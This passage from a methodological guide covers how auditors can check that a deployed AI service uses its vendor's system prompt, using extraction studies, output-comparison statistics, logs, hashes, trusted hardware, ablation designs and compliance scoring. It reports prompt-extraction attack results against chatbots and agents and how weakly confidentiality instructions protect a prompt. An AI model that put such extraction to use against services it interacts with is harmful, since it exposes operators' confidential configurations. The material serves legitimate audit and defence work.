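Li and colleagues therefore also counted structural keywords, the terms in a prompt that name its roles, operations and constraints, and measured what share of them the recovered text contained. They tested a chatbot with 150 prompts, and their best method recovered about 31% of these keywords on average. With an older method, recovery got worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 4,000. They then tested six agents, systems that operate a phone, browser or computer for the user:

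| Agent | Similarity of whole text | Structural keywords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 82% | 77% |
| Agent-S | 87% | 35% |
| AppAgent | 83% | 33% |
| BrowserUse | 86% | 27% |
| UFO | 79% | 17% |
| SeeAct | 78% | 4% |

The similarity scores differ by at most nine points, but the share of keywords recovered ranges from most to almost none. Li and colleagues suggest that SeeAct's very long tool descriptions overwhelmed the rest of its prompt.

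An instruction to keep the prompt confidential has a similar effect. It cut keyword recovery on the chatbot from 50% to 15%, but similarity only from 81% to 73%. Zheng and colleagues found that a brief instruction of this kind reduced similarity by just 6% and concluded that it offers little protection. A particular rule may be much better protected than that figure suggests, because the recovered text can keep the general sense of a prompt while losing its details.

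If the housing assistant's recovered prompt lacks the line about conflicting pages, the auditor has learned very little. Finding the line is more informative, provided the auditor didn't suggest it by asking whether the assistant has such a rule. With the vendor's help, the auditor could also add a meaningless marker that the model could not have learned in training, and check whether the model reproduces it. Zheng and colleagues tried something similar with made-up keys and passwords but gave it up, partly because these "proved impractical to extract". A marker that doesn't look like a secret might work better.

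### Comparing the answers

An auditor who already has the vendor's text can test whether the live service uses it without asking the model about itself. As a further check on recovered prompts, Li and colleagues ran a service with the recovered text and compared its answers with the original's. In the housing case, the auditor would run a test copy of the assistant with the vendor's text and compare its answers with those of the live service. Answers vary from one run to the next, so the auditor needs a way to distinguish this variation from a difference between the two systems.

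Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test for this purpose. Levin and colleagues had designed it to detect whether someone was using a proprietary prompt without permission. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of questions and ask each one k times under both configurations.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding.
3. Average the embeddings for each configuration, and compute the cosine similarity between the two averages.
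4. For each question, pool the 2k answers, shuffle them and deal them into two new groups of k. Recompute the similarity between the averages.
5. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity was as low as in the real data, or lower.
6. If the p-value is below 0.05, conclude that the prompts differ. Otherwise, report insufficient evidence.

The shuffle shows how far apart the averages would be if the configurations made no difference. If both ran the same prompt, the labels "live" and "test copy" would be arbitrary, and reassigning them at random should give a similarity as low as the real one about half the time. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles do so, the p-value is 0.008, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Labels are shuffled within each question so that an answer about rent is never swapped with one about training grants.

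Kröger and Barkett tested the method by adding a bias to a neutral prompt. In one experiment the bias gave the model a religious outlook, and in another it made the model sympathise with a political controversy or conspiracy theory without saying so. Each experiment used five general questions. Some pairs of prompts were identical, to check for false alarms.

| Added bias | Model | Changed pairs detected | Identical pairs wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
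|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.98 |
| Political | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Political | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.99 |
| Political | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.98 |
| Conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |

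Across the experiments, the test wrongly flagged 5 of 196 identical pairs, or 2.6%, which is within the 5% that the threshold allows. The Grok 4 experiment is the closest to a real audit because it started from xAI's published prompt, which is long and detailed. But all 37 changed pairs used the same edit, which added conservative or religious language to several of the prompt's rules, so the result doesn't show that the test would detect the loss of a single line about conflicting pages.

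The test can also be too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt produced detectable differences, though a typing error is unlikely to affect whether an answer admits conflicting evidence. To find out whether a difference matters, the auditor has to score the answers against the policy. Something other than the prompt may also cause a difference. Kröger and Barkett changed only system prompts, but a live service can also differ from a test copy in its model version, retrieved pages or filters. At the 5% threshold, an auditor who tested an unchanged service every week could also expect two or three false alarms a year.

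If the test finds no difference, the two prompts may still differ, because there were too few answers or because the questions didn't involve the rule. For example, two prompts that differ only in the line about conflicting pages could produce the same answers to every question about office opening hours. The auditor can check for this by deleting the line from the test copy and running the comparison again. If the test still finds no difference, the earlier result is no evidence that the live service uses the line.

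That check would probably succeed for Service A from the earlier example, which depends heavily on its prompt. Service B complies almost as often without its prompt, so its answers would look much the same whether or not the live service used the prompt. Comparing outputs can therefore help confirm that an instruction is in use only if it noticeably changes the answers, so the auditor of Service B needs records from the server.

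### Server logs

A server log can contain the complete text that the service sent to the model for each request, after the code had filled in the template and added any retrieved pages. The auditor can use such logs to check whether the housing line reached the model for a particular user on a particular day. The logs would also show a fault in the code that assembles the prompt, which might not be visible in the stored template. xAI blamed a fault of this kind for Grok's behaviour in July 2025.

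A program can search every logged request for the exact line. If privacy rules require staff to remove personal details by hand first, the auditor may have to settle for a sample, which the auditor should draw at random. If all 300 requests in a random sample contain the line, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of requests lack it, but the sample could still miss a short lapse. xAI said its faulty update was live for 16 hours. With steady traffic, a random sample of 300 requests from a whole year would miss a lapse of that length about 58% of the time.

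The operator's log normally stops at the point where the operator sends the request to the model's developer, so it won't contain anything the developer adds afterwards. The operator also controls the log and could alter it before the auditor arrives.

A cryptographic hash makes later alterations detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing a comma gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that matches. A vendor can use this to commit itself to a prompt without publishing it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language-model services, gives the standard form:

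commitment = Hash(prompt joined to a random string)

The vendor publishes a hash of the system prompt and a random string on the day of the audit. If there is a dispute, the vendor reveals the prompt and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the prompt by hashing likely candidates. The vendor could commit to each day's log in the same way.

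Hashes can also show where a request changed along the way. *AEX* (2026) proposes separate hashes for the request that a customer's software sends, the request executed after any authorised rewriting, and the output. Comparing the first two would reveal that an intermediary had changed the text. But the second hash is optional and covers only the "publicly explainable" request, so an auditor would have to ask whether that includes confidential instructions.

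A hash can show that the text of a system prompt hasn't changed, but it doesn't prove that the service used that prompt. A vendor could hash a good prompt and run a different one, or write false log entries from the start.

### Trusted hardware

With attestation, the processor certifies which program is running, which reduces the need to trust the vendor. Some processors can run code in an isolated region, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operating system cannot read or modify. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists versions from Intel, AMD and Arm.

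For the housing assistant, a complete proof would work like this:

1. The processor loads the program that runs the assistant into the isolated region and computes a hash of it.
2. The processor signs a report containing that hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report includes a fresh random number from the auditor, so the vendor can't reuse an old report.
3. The program combines the system prompt with the user's question and runs the model.
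4. The program signs a hash that covers the prompt, the inputs, the model and the answer.
5. The auditor, who has seen the prompt in confidence, recomputes the hash and checks both signatures.

The first two steps identify the program. The fourth comes from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which calls the result a proof of inference. Replacing the prompt, a question or the model would invalidate the signature. The signature matters because the hardware's report covers the software that the system launched with, but a service may load its prompt from a database later.

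The proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". The housing vendor's program could sign a hash of the agreed prompt and then add another instruction before running the model. To rule this out, an auditor has to read the source code and confirm that the compiled program's hash matches the one in the processor's report. The auditor should also compare the signed answer with the one on the user's screen, because an output filter may have changed it after signing.

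An auditor who relies on trusted hardware still has to trust its manufacturer and its security. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by proving that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. According to *IMMACULATE*, they give stronger guarantees but require far more computation, while trusted hardware runs at close to normal speed.

In 2026 the isolated regions are established technology, but the schemes for tying a particular prompt to a particular answer come from research papers. An agency that wants such proofs should specify them in the contract before the vendor builds the service. It should also ask the vendor to hash the fixed part of the prompt separately from the parts that vary by user, because otherwise a new date or council area would change the fingerprint.

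## Setting up the comparison

Once the auditor has the housing assistant's system prompt and evidence that the live service uses it, they can plan the on and off conditions. The result will depend on how much of the prompt they remove, what they put in its place, which copy of the service answers the questions, and what stays the same between runs.

### The whole prompt, one line or every line

Suppose the vendor's prompt contains 30 instructions, including "If official pages disagree, tell the user". A full ablation removes all 30 and measures how much the service depends on text that someone could quickly edit or lose. A clause-level ablation removes only that line, to test the vendor's claim that it makes the assistant tell users about such disagreements.

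The auditor can also remove each instruction in turn while keeping the other 29, which may reveal unexpected effects. Anthropic did this in April 2026 after users complained that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. The line had passed weeks of internal testing. When engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, they found that performance on one test was 3% lower with the line included.

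When comparing a service with and without part of its system prompt, the choice of tests matters as much as the choice of text to remove. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. That is good evidence about coding, but the deleted text could still have affected behaviour that the evaluations didn't cover.

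Testing every instruction is expensive. With 200 questions and five answers to each, comparing the full prompt with one shortened version takes 2,000 answers, while testing all 30 instructions takes 31,000. *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a study of instruction files for web-development agents, examined the parts of a file only if the whole file had an effect. An auditor who did the same would save money but could miss helpful and harmful instructions whose effects cancel out, as they might in Service D.

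A prompt may also state the same rule more than once. *Beyond Recall* (2026) replaced single sentences in descriptions of people's behaviour with neutral filler of the same length. It found no clear effect, possibly because other sentences described the same behaviour. If the housing prompt also contains "Be open about gaps in the guidance", the auditor should test a version with both lines removed. The remaining text also has to make sense. If the next instruction begins "In that case, link to both pages", the words "that case" would refer to nothing once the line before them was removed.

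### An empty prompt, a neutral default or a placebo

An empty prompt removes much more than the policy. The housing prompt probably also includes the model's role as an adviser to the public on housing support, a note that it can search official pages, today's date and formatting instructions. Without the date, the model may treat an old page as current. Removing the formatting instructions may lead to longer answers with more room for caveats, which could raise the compliance rate in the off condition. None of these changes would show whether the line about conflicting pages works.

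A neutral default avoids this problem by keeping the role, tools, date and format and leaving out the instructions about behaviour. *Mind the GAP* (2026) used this approach to study whether models that behave safely in conversation also use tools safely. Every version of the prompt gave the model the same role, tools and context. The neutral version added nothing else, another added a safety instruction, and another urged the model to use its tools as much as possible.

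The auditor could also reverse the housing line on a test copy, so that it reads "If official pages disagree, give only the newer answer". If reversing the line changes the answers but deleting it doesn't, the model is following the line but would have admitted conflicts without it. If neither changes the answers, the model may be ignoring the line, or another layer may be overriding it. This would help with Service B, where deletion alone can't show whether the instruction is redundant or ineffective.

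To make a placebo prompt, the auditor replaces the line with another of similar length and form, such as "If official pages list phone numbers, put them last", so the model still receives 30 instructions. Any difference in compliance is then more likely to come from the original line's content than from the amount of text before the question. *Chunky Post-Training* did not distinguish between these two explanations.

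Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, used both section-by-section removal and a placebo. Huang tested "skills", reusable instruction files that a language model had written for data-science work, on 56 tasks with nine model configurations. Each file contained a procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Huang removed the examples, the notes or both, and also ran the tasks with no file. The placebo file was about setting up office supplies and had the same layout as the original and a length within 1% of it.

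| Text placed before the task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Office-supplies placebo | 66.9% |
| Full data-science file | 67.5% |

The placebo splits the overall difference into two parts:

full − none = (full − placebo) + (placebo − none)

−0.8 = 0.6 + (−1.4) percentage points

The data-science content added 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to +3.4. Putting a long file before the task may have subtracted 1.4 points, but the confidence interval for this effect also includes zero. Removing sections also made little difference, since the pass rates with no file, the full file and the three shortened files were all within 1.2 points of each other.

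Huang put the files in the user's message, so the numbers may not carry over to system prompts. The experiment also had no expert-written file, so it's unclear whether good guidance would have measurably improved results on these tasks. An auditor can guard against this problem with a positive control, an instruction that should have an obvious effect if the model receives it. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to put a particular comment at the start of every function. Without the instruction, Claude Code added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. The housing auditor could similarly ask the test copy to end every answer with a harmless reference code.

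Huang treats the office-supplies file as a control but not as a "harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can still change a model's behaviour. Running the housing test with two different placebos would show whether the choice of placebo matters.

### Crossing the prompt with the output filter

The housing line and the output filter can each compensate when the other is off, so the auditor needs results for all four combinations: both on, only the line on, only the filter on, and both off.

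Two runs can supply all four sets of scores if the filter acts only on finished drafts. The auditor generates one set of drafts with the line and one without it, scores them, passes the same drafts through the filter and scores them again. Reusing the drafts also prevents random differences between them from affecting the measured effect of the filter. This method works for single questions but not for long conversations, where the user's next message depends on the filtered answer.

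A single number then summarises how the safeguards combine. With the invented rates used earlier, it is:

interaction = effect of the line with the filter on − effect of the line with the filter off

= (96 − 95) − (95 − 40) = −54 points

A large negative number means the effects of the line and the filter overlap substantially. A positive number means each works better with the other, and a number near zero means their combined effect is roughly the sum of their separate effects. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), one protective layer contributed about three times as much alone as it did with another layer switched on.

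The auditor should also record which component produced each result. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) did this for a filter called Jev, which cut the answer rate for harmful requests from 73.2% to 2.4%. In the same experiment, the filter blocked 24 harmless requests and the model refused another three. A tester who saw only the final outcomes might have blamed the model for all 27.

For the housing assistant, the main designs are:

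| Design | Versions to compare | What a difference in compliance would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full ablation, empty | Whole prompt; no prompt | The prompt matters, perhaps only through its role, tools, date or format |
| Full ablation, neutral default | Whole prompt; role, tools, date and format only | The instructions about behaviour matter as a group |
| Clause deletion | Whole prompt; same prompt without the line | The line matters, or the change in length does |
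| Clause placebo | Whole prompt; line replaced with an unrelated one | The content of the line probably matters |
| Reversal | Whole prompt; line reversed | The model responds to the line |
| Each clause in turn | Whole prompt; 30 versions that each lack one instruction | Which instructions matter while the others remain |
| Prompt by filter | Line on or off, with filter on or off | Whether the line and the filter back each other up |

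The clause placebo is the best single choice for testing the vendor's claim about the line. If the service has an output filter, the auditor should run the placebo with the filter on and off. If the agency mainly wants to know what would happen without the whole prompt, the empty prompt is the right comparison, because losing the prompt would also remove the role and the date.

### Where to run the test

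An outsider who tests the live product can measure its behavior only with the system prompt on. To test with the prompt off as well, an auditor can use either a copy of the service that the vendor runs for the audit or the developer interface (API), through which software sends requests directly to a model.

On an API, the auditor can paste in the vendor's prompt, delete a line and run thousands of questions cheaply. This tests the underlying model with the vendor's prompt, but it leaves out the vendor's page index, filters and saved user settings unless the auditor rebuilds them.

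Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much such differences can matter. They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the public chatbot and the closest matching API. The API's answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For five of the systems, the researchers then added system prompts that circulate publicly. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The prompts did have some effect, since they made repeated answers less consistent, as the chatbots' answers were.

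Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the prompts were current or that the chatbot and the API ran exactly the same model. An outside auditor would have the same difficulty, and there is no standard correction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored higher through the API (34.7) than on the web (12.6), while Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web (35.7) than through the API (15.0).

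An auditor should never take the on condition from the live product and the off condition from an API, because the comparison would include everything else that separates the two. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which compared product recommendations from chatbots and APIs, cautions that the differences it found don't measure the effect of the access method alone, partly because the model settings also differed.

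Even on an API, an outsider can rarely switch off the provider's own safeguards. *SayDo* (2026) tested whether leading models would carry out dangerous tasks, both in chat and when controlling robots. In its single-exchange tests, the provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 cases, mostly on a task that called for mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid. *SayDo* counted these blocks as refusals, which makes sense for judging the service as a whole. An auditor measuring the effect of a prompt should count them separately, because a filter that blocks the answer in both conditions hides any effect the prompt has.

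A vendor-run copy of the service is usually the best place for the housing test. It can include the real page index and filters, and the vendor can switch its own layers on and off, though it may be unable to remove the model developer's instructions and filters. The auditor also has to check that the copy matches the live service, for example by using Kröger and Barkett's shuffling test to compare answers from the two.

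In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to submit questions of their own choice and see the answers. They value this access because it produces evidence about the system itself without exposing its code. They acknowledge that it can't reveal the developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice. To measure the effect of a system prompt, the auditor must also be able to change the prompt.

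| Access | Comparisons it permits | What the auditor still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the live product | Compliance across topics, languages and dates | Create an off condition |
| Control of the prompt on an API | Full ablation, clause ablation and placebos on the underlying model | Test the vendor's filters and page index |
| Control of the prompt and filters in the vendor's copy | All the designs for the housing example | Confirm that the copy matches the live service without further evidence |
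| Logs of the live service | Drafts before and after filtering; requests with and without the line, if a fault dropped it | Choose which requests lacked the line |
| Weights and checkpoints | The same prompts on successive versions of the model | Reproduce the product without its other parts |

Weights come last in the table because they are the hardest kind of access to get, but for this comparison an auditor would learn more from a working copy of the service.

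### What to keep the same

The comparison needs the same model in both conditions, but a provider can release a new model on the same day it changes the prompt. Anthropic added its word limit to Claude Code's prompt on the day it released Opus 4.7, and could separate the two effects by running both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with and without the limit.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed. The auditor should therefore ask for a fixed version and alternate between the on and off conditions instead of finishing one before starting the other. Wang and colleagues had their software wait until every session was ready, then send each question to all of them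 within seconds.

Other parts of the housing assistant need the same care:

- Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses words. The auditor should copy the live settings, because the aim is to learn about the live service. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers anyway, as Huang notes.
- For retrieval, the auditor can save the pages found for each question and supply them again in both conditions. If the system prompt also guides the model's searches, that would remove part of the prompt's effect. The auditor should then freeze the page index and let each version search it.
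- Tools and filters should change only when the design switches one of them off, and memory should be off or empty.
- The prompt should occupy the same position as in the live service. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved identical rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash.

The users have to be comparable as well. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) studied a career-advice chatbot that ran on GPT-4o under two system prompts. Only the later prompt included an instruction to ask "gently challenging" questions. Under both prompts, the chatbot challenged users in only about 1% of its messages. The similar rates suggest that the instruction did nothing, but students used the chatbot with the earlier prompt and a national sample used it with the later one, so a difference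 between the groups could have hidden an effect. Nepal and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive.

### What to vary

If the auditor keeps everything except the system prompt the same, the result may apply only to short, polite questions in English. The housing assistant also has to follow its rule with people who write in Welsh or Polish, make spelling mistakes or leave out relevant facts. The auditor can write each question in several forms, run every form in both conditions and report the prompt effect for each form, in case the instruction works in English but fails in Polish.

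The housing test should also include questions on which the official pages agree. An assistant that added "official guidance may conflict" to every answer would get a perfect score on the 200 conflict questions, but it would wrongly report a conflict on these. Similarly, *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents break workplace rules, includes versions of its tasks without the rule to catch agents that are cautious for no reason.

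The wording of the instruction can matter as much as its presence. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one rule in four phrasings. The rule required a particular comment in every function the agent added or changed.

| Phrasing of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment …" | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
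| Conditional: "If you add or modify …" | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify … without …" | 70.7% | 17.3% |

Both models followed the conditional version less often than the direct one. The housing line is also conditional, so its vendor might do better with "Report every disagreement between official pages". But Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence in each style, and a coding comment is much simpler than a judgement about evidence. A poor result for one sentence doesn't show that no instruction could work, so a vendor trying to improve its wording should test several versions. An auditor judging the live service should test the vendor's exact words.

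Compliance can also change as a conversation or task goes on. In McMillan's experiment, each further function that Claude Code wrote had about 5.6% lower odds of containing the required comment, although the decline wasn't steady. McMillan hadn't set out to test this pattern and found it during the analysis. The rule's position in the file made no detectable difference.

Earlier messages can also trigger behaviour that a question asked on its own would not. After Grok made extremist posts, xAI said that faulty instructions had made it reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech (quoted in Willison, 2025). A comparison that asked every question in a new conversation could have missed this.

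For long conversations, the auditor has to decide how to produce the user's messages. A fixed script gives both conditions the same messages, but the later ones may not fit the assistant's answers. Kirgis and colleagues had another language model play the user for 20 turns. Its replies fit the conversation, but they can differ between conditions, so the measured effect includes the prompt's influence on what the user says next. A simulated user gives a better idea of how the whole service performs, but a script is better for isolating the effect of the housing line.

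Some users will resist the rule. A person worried about losing housing support might write "Just give me a yes or no", or insist that the council has already confirmed the grant doesn't count. *SayDo* separately counts cases where a model did something dangerous only after the user pushed back. The housing auditor could score each answer before and after the same objection, with the line on and off. The line might have little effect on the first answer but stop the assistant from dropping its warning when the user objects.

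## Measuring the difference and the rate of compliance

The test runs give the auditor several hundred answers from each condition. Someone then has to decide whether each answer meets the contract's requirement to acknowledge uncertainty. The contract doesn't specify whether "Rules can change, so check with your council" is enough when two official pages disagree.

### From a vague policy to a scoring rule

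Political neutrality is even harder to define. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) turned it into a yes-or-no verdict. They asked senior specialists to assess real AI answers and explain their reasoning, then built a flowchart from the steps the specialists had in common.

The flowchart starts by classifying the user's question, because what counts as neutral depends on what the user asked for. If a user asks for the case for one side, the model should make that case, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality. If a question contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If a user asks what a government should do, the model should give a balanced answer. Each type of question has its own named rules, with examples of answers that pass and fail. For some rules, the scorer removes or substitutes words to see whether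 the verdict changes. The final verdict is whether the answer shows "approximate neutrality".

The housing rule can work in the same way. The scorer first checks whether the official pages conflict, leave a gap or agree, and then applies the rule for that case. For the question about the training grant, the examples might be:

| Official pages | Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | "One page counts the grant as income and an older page doesn't. Ask your council which applies." | Pass | It identifies the conflict |
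| Conflict | "It probably counts, because the newer page says so, but an older page disagrees." | Pass | The contract allows a judgement if the user learns of the conflict |
| Conflict | "No, it doesn't count." | Fail | It hides the conflict, even if "no" is correct |
| Conflict | "No, it doesn't count. Rules can change, so check with your council." | Fail | The warning would fit any question |
| Agree | "Official pages disagree about this." | False alarm | There is no conflict to report |

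A removal test helps the scorer judge the fourth answer. The warning doesn't count if the reader would know just as much about the official pages without it.

A rule is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts independently judge about 160 answers. Their agreement on neutrality was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.83, and the researchers had set a minimum of 0.67. The experts' agreement on whether a biased answer leaned left or right was only 0.65.

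The researchers then built a judge model, a language model that scores answers, and compared its verdicts with those the experts had agreed on. Its F1 score on 159 answers was 0.86. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

In a related task, the written standards made a large difference. A judge built with the experts' standards agreed closely with the experts about which citations were bad (0.79 on kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement). When Claude wrote its own standards, agreement was 0.03. That comparison was preliminary, and Claude could revise its work only once and had no expert labels to learn from.

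Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might draw the lines elsewhere. The same is true of the housing rule, so the agency should approve that rule before the auditor sees any results. Scorers shouldn't know which condition each answer came from.

### Differences that matter

Kröger and Barkett's shuffling test can detect that two sets of answers differ, but the auditor needs the scoring rule to tell whether they differ in how they treat conflicting pages or in length. A relevant difference can also be a drop in compliance. *Operational Alignment* reports an experiment that changed one detail of a deployment at a time and kept the facts relevant to the rule the same. It covered 209,072 matched pairs of decisions by eight leading models. In one configuration, a reminder about the regulation increased violations of the rule by 62 percentage points, and an auditor who tested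 only for a difference would have concluded that the reminder worked.

Pass-or-fail scoring can miss large changes in an answer that still passes. *Spec Discretion Under Operator Framing*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measured changes in both the answers and their pass-or-fail results. It used 60 questions that leave a model room for judgement and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers varied four features of the operator's system prompt: the persona, how vulnerable it assumed the user to be, its stance on knowledge and its orientation towards authority. They tested every combination, so they could separate the features' effects.

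Changing the prompt shifted two of the three models' compliance with their developers' published rules by 21 to 33 points. Anthropic's model changed least and OpenAI's most. Orientation towards authority had the largest effect, while the persona had no detectable effect on compliance.

The researchers also rated each answer's position on a scale. The position moved by at least one step on 97% to 100% of the questions, and a pass-or-fail score would have missed much of that movement. Chance may account for part of it. Combining four features in every possible way produces at least 16 prompts, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the study compared the highest and lowest ratings across all the prompts, a one-step gap could sometimes appear even if the prompts had no effect. An auditor can check for this by asking a question the same number of times under a single prompt.

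The housing auditor could add a scale from "hides the conflict" to "explains what each page says". Two versions of the prompt might both reach 96% compliance, even though one produces clear explanations and the other produces admissions that barely pass.

### What 400 questions can establish

Suppose the auditor puts 400 independent questions to Service A in each condition, and people score every answer correctly. With the prompt on, 384 answers comply (96%). With it off, 244 do (61%). The prompt effect is 35 points, but another 400 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary:

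standard error = √[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 400] ≈ 2.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 30 to 40 points, so the prompt clearly has a large effect.

The same data don't establish that Service A meets the contract, which requires a 95% compliance rate. The Wilson method, which suits rates near 0% or 100%, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93.6% to 97.5%, so the result is consistent with a true rate of 94%.

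To show that the true rate is above 95%, the auditor can use a one-sided test at the 5% level. A service with a true rate of exactly 95% then has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing. With 400 questions, a service needs at least 388 good answers to pass, and one with a true rate of 96% would pass only about one time in five.

More questions improve the odds. For a required rate r and a true rate t, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately:

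n = {[1.645 × √(r(1 − r)) + 0.842 × √(t(1 − t))] / (t − r)}²

| True compliance rate | Questions needed to show that it is above 95% |
|---|---|
| 96% | 2,740 |
| 97% | 630 |
| 98% | 250 |

Judging Service A takes so many questions because it is only one point above the requirement. Service C is much easier to judge. If it gives 280 good answers out of 400, its interval runs from about 65% to 74%, so nobody could reasonably claim that it complies.

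Service A gave 384 good answers out of 400, which is not enough evidence for its vendor to show compliance or for the agency to show noncompliance. The contract should therefore specify which party has the burden of proof and how many questions the test will use.

Some failures are too serious for a contract to allow in 5% of answers. Suppose the agency also forbids the assistant to invent official pages, and the auditor finds no invented pages in n answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. After 400 answers with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or one in 133. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers with no failures.

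This rule of three also works when there are no successes. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) applied it in *Catching One in Five* to an automated quality check that had caught none of 23 known defects. The check's true catch rate could still have been as high as 13%.

### Pairs, clusters and repeated tests

The interval for Service A's prompt effect treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. If the auditor asks the same questions in both conditions, the effect depends only on the questions where the verdict changes. Let b be the number of answers that the prompt repairs and c the number that it spoils:

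prompt effect = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose Service B's prompt changes 8 of 400 answers from noncompliant to compliant and 4 from compliant to noncompliant. Compliance rises by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.7. If the auditor ignored the pairing, the interval would widen to between −1.9 and 3.9. Pairing narrows the interval less for Service A, where the prompt changes the verdict on at least 140 questions.

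Service B's interval includes zero, but this doesn't prove the prompt has no effect. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, make the same point about their own comparisons of ways to audit stored logs. An auditor who wants to show that an effect is negligible has to decide beforehand how small an effect counts as negligible. If the agency sets the limit at 3 points in either direction, Service B's whole interval falls within it. If the limit is 2 points, the result is inconclusive.

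All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the auditor writes 40 scenarios and words each one in 10 ways. An assistant that misses the conflict in one version of the training-grant question will probably miss it in others, so 400 such questions provide less information than 400 unrelated ones. With m questions in each cluster and a correlation ρ between answers in the same cluster, the effective number is:

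effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

For m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 400 questions give about as much information as 108 independent ones, which widens the interval for Service A's compliance rate to 90.5% to 98.4%. Five answers to the same question also form a cluster, and an auditor who counts them as five separate questions will overstate the precision of the result.

A cluster bootstrap handles this without the auditor needing to know the correlation. A program draws whole scenarios at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test, and then recalculates the prompt effect. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) uses this method to compare system prompts on 15 models, redrawing the results for both prompts together to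 keep the comparison paired. Nagarajan and colleagues redrew individual logs within each task and then, for their main comparisons, whole tasks. They counted a difference only if both intervals excluded zero.

An auditor can also fit a statistical model with separate terms for the prompt, the topic and the difficulty of each question. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit models of this kind in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. Such a model can show how much of the variation comes from each source and which questions are unusually hard.

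Testing many instructions at once creates false alarms. If none of the housing prompt's 30 instructions had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce one or two apparent effects on average. The auditor can set a stricter threshold for each test, for example by dividing the 5% by 30. Or they can name the line about conflicting pages as the main comparison before the test and treat any other finding as a lead to check with new questions.

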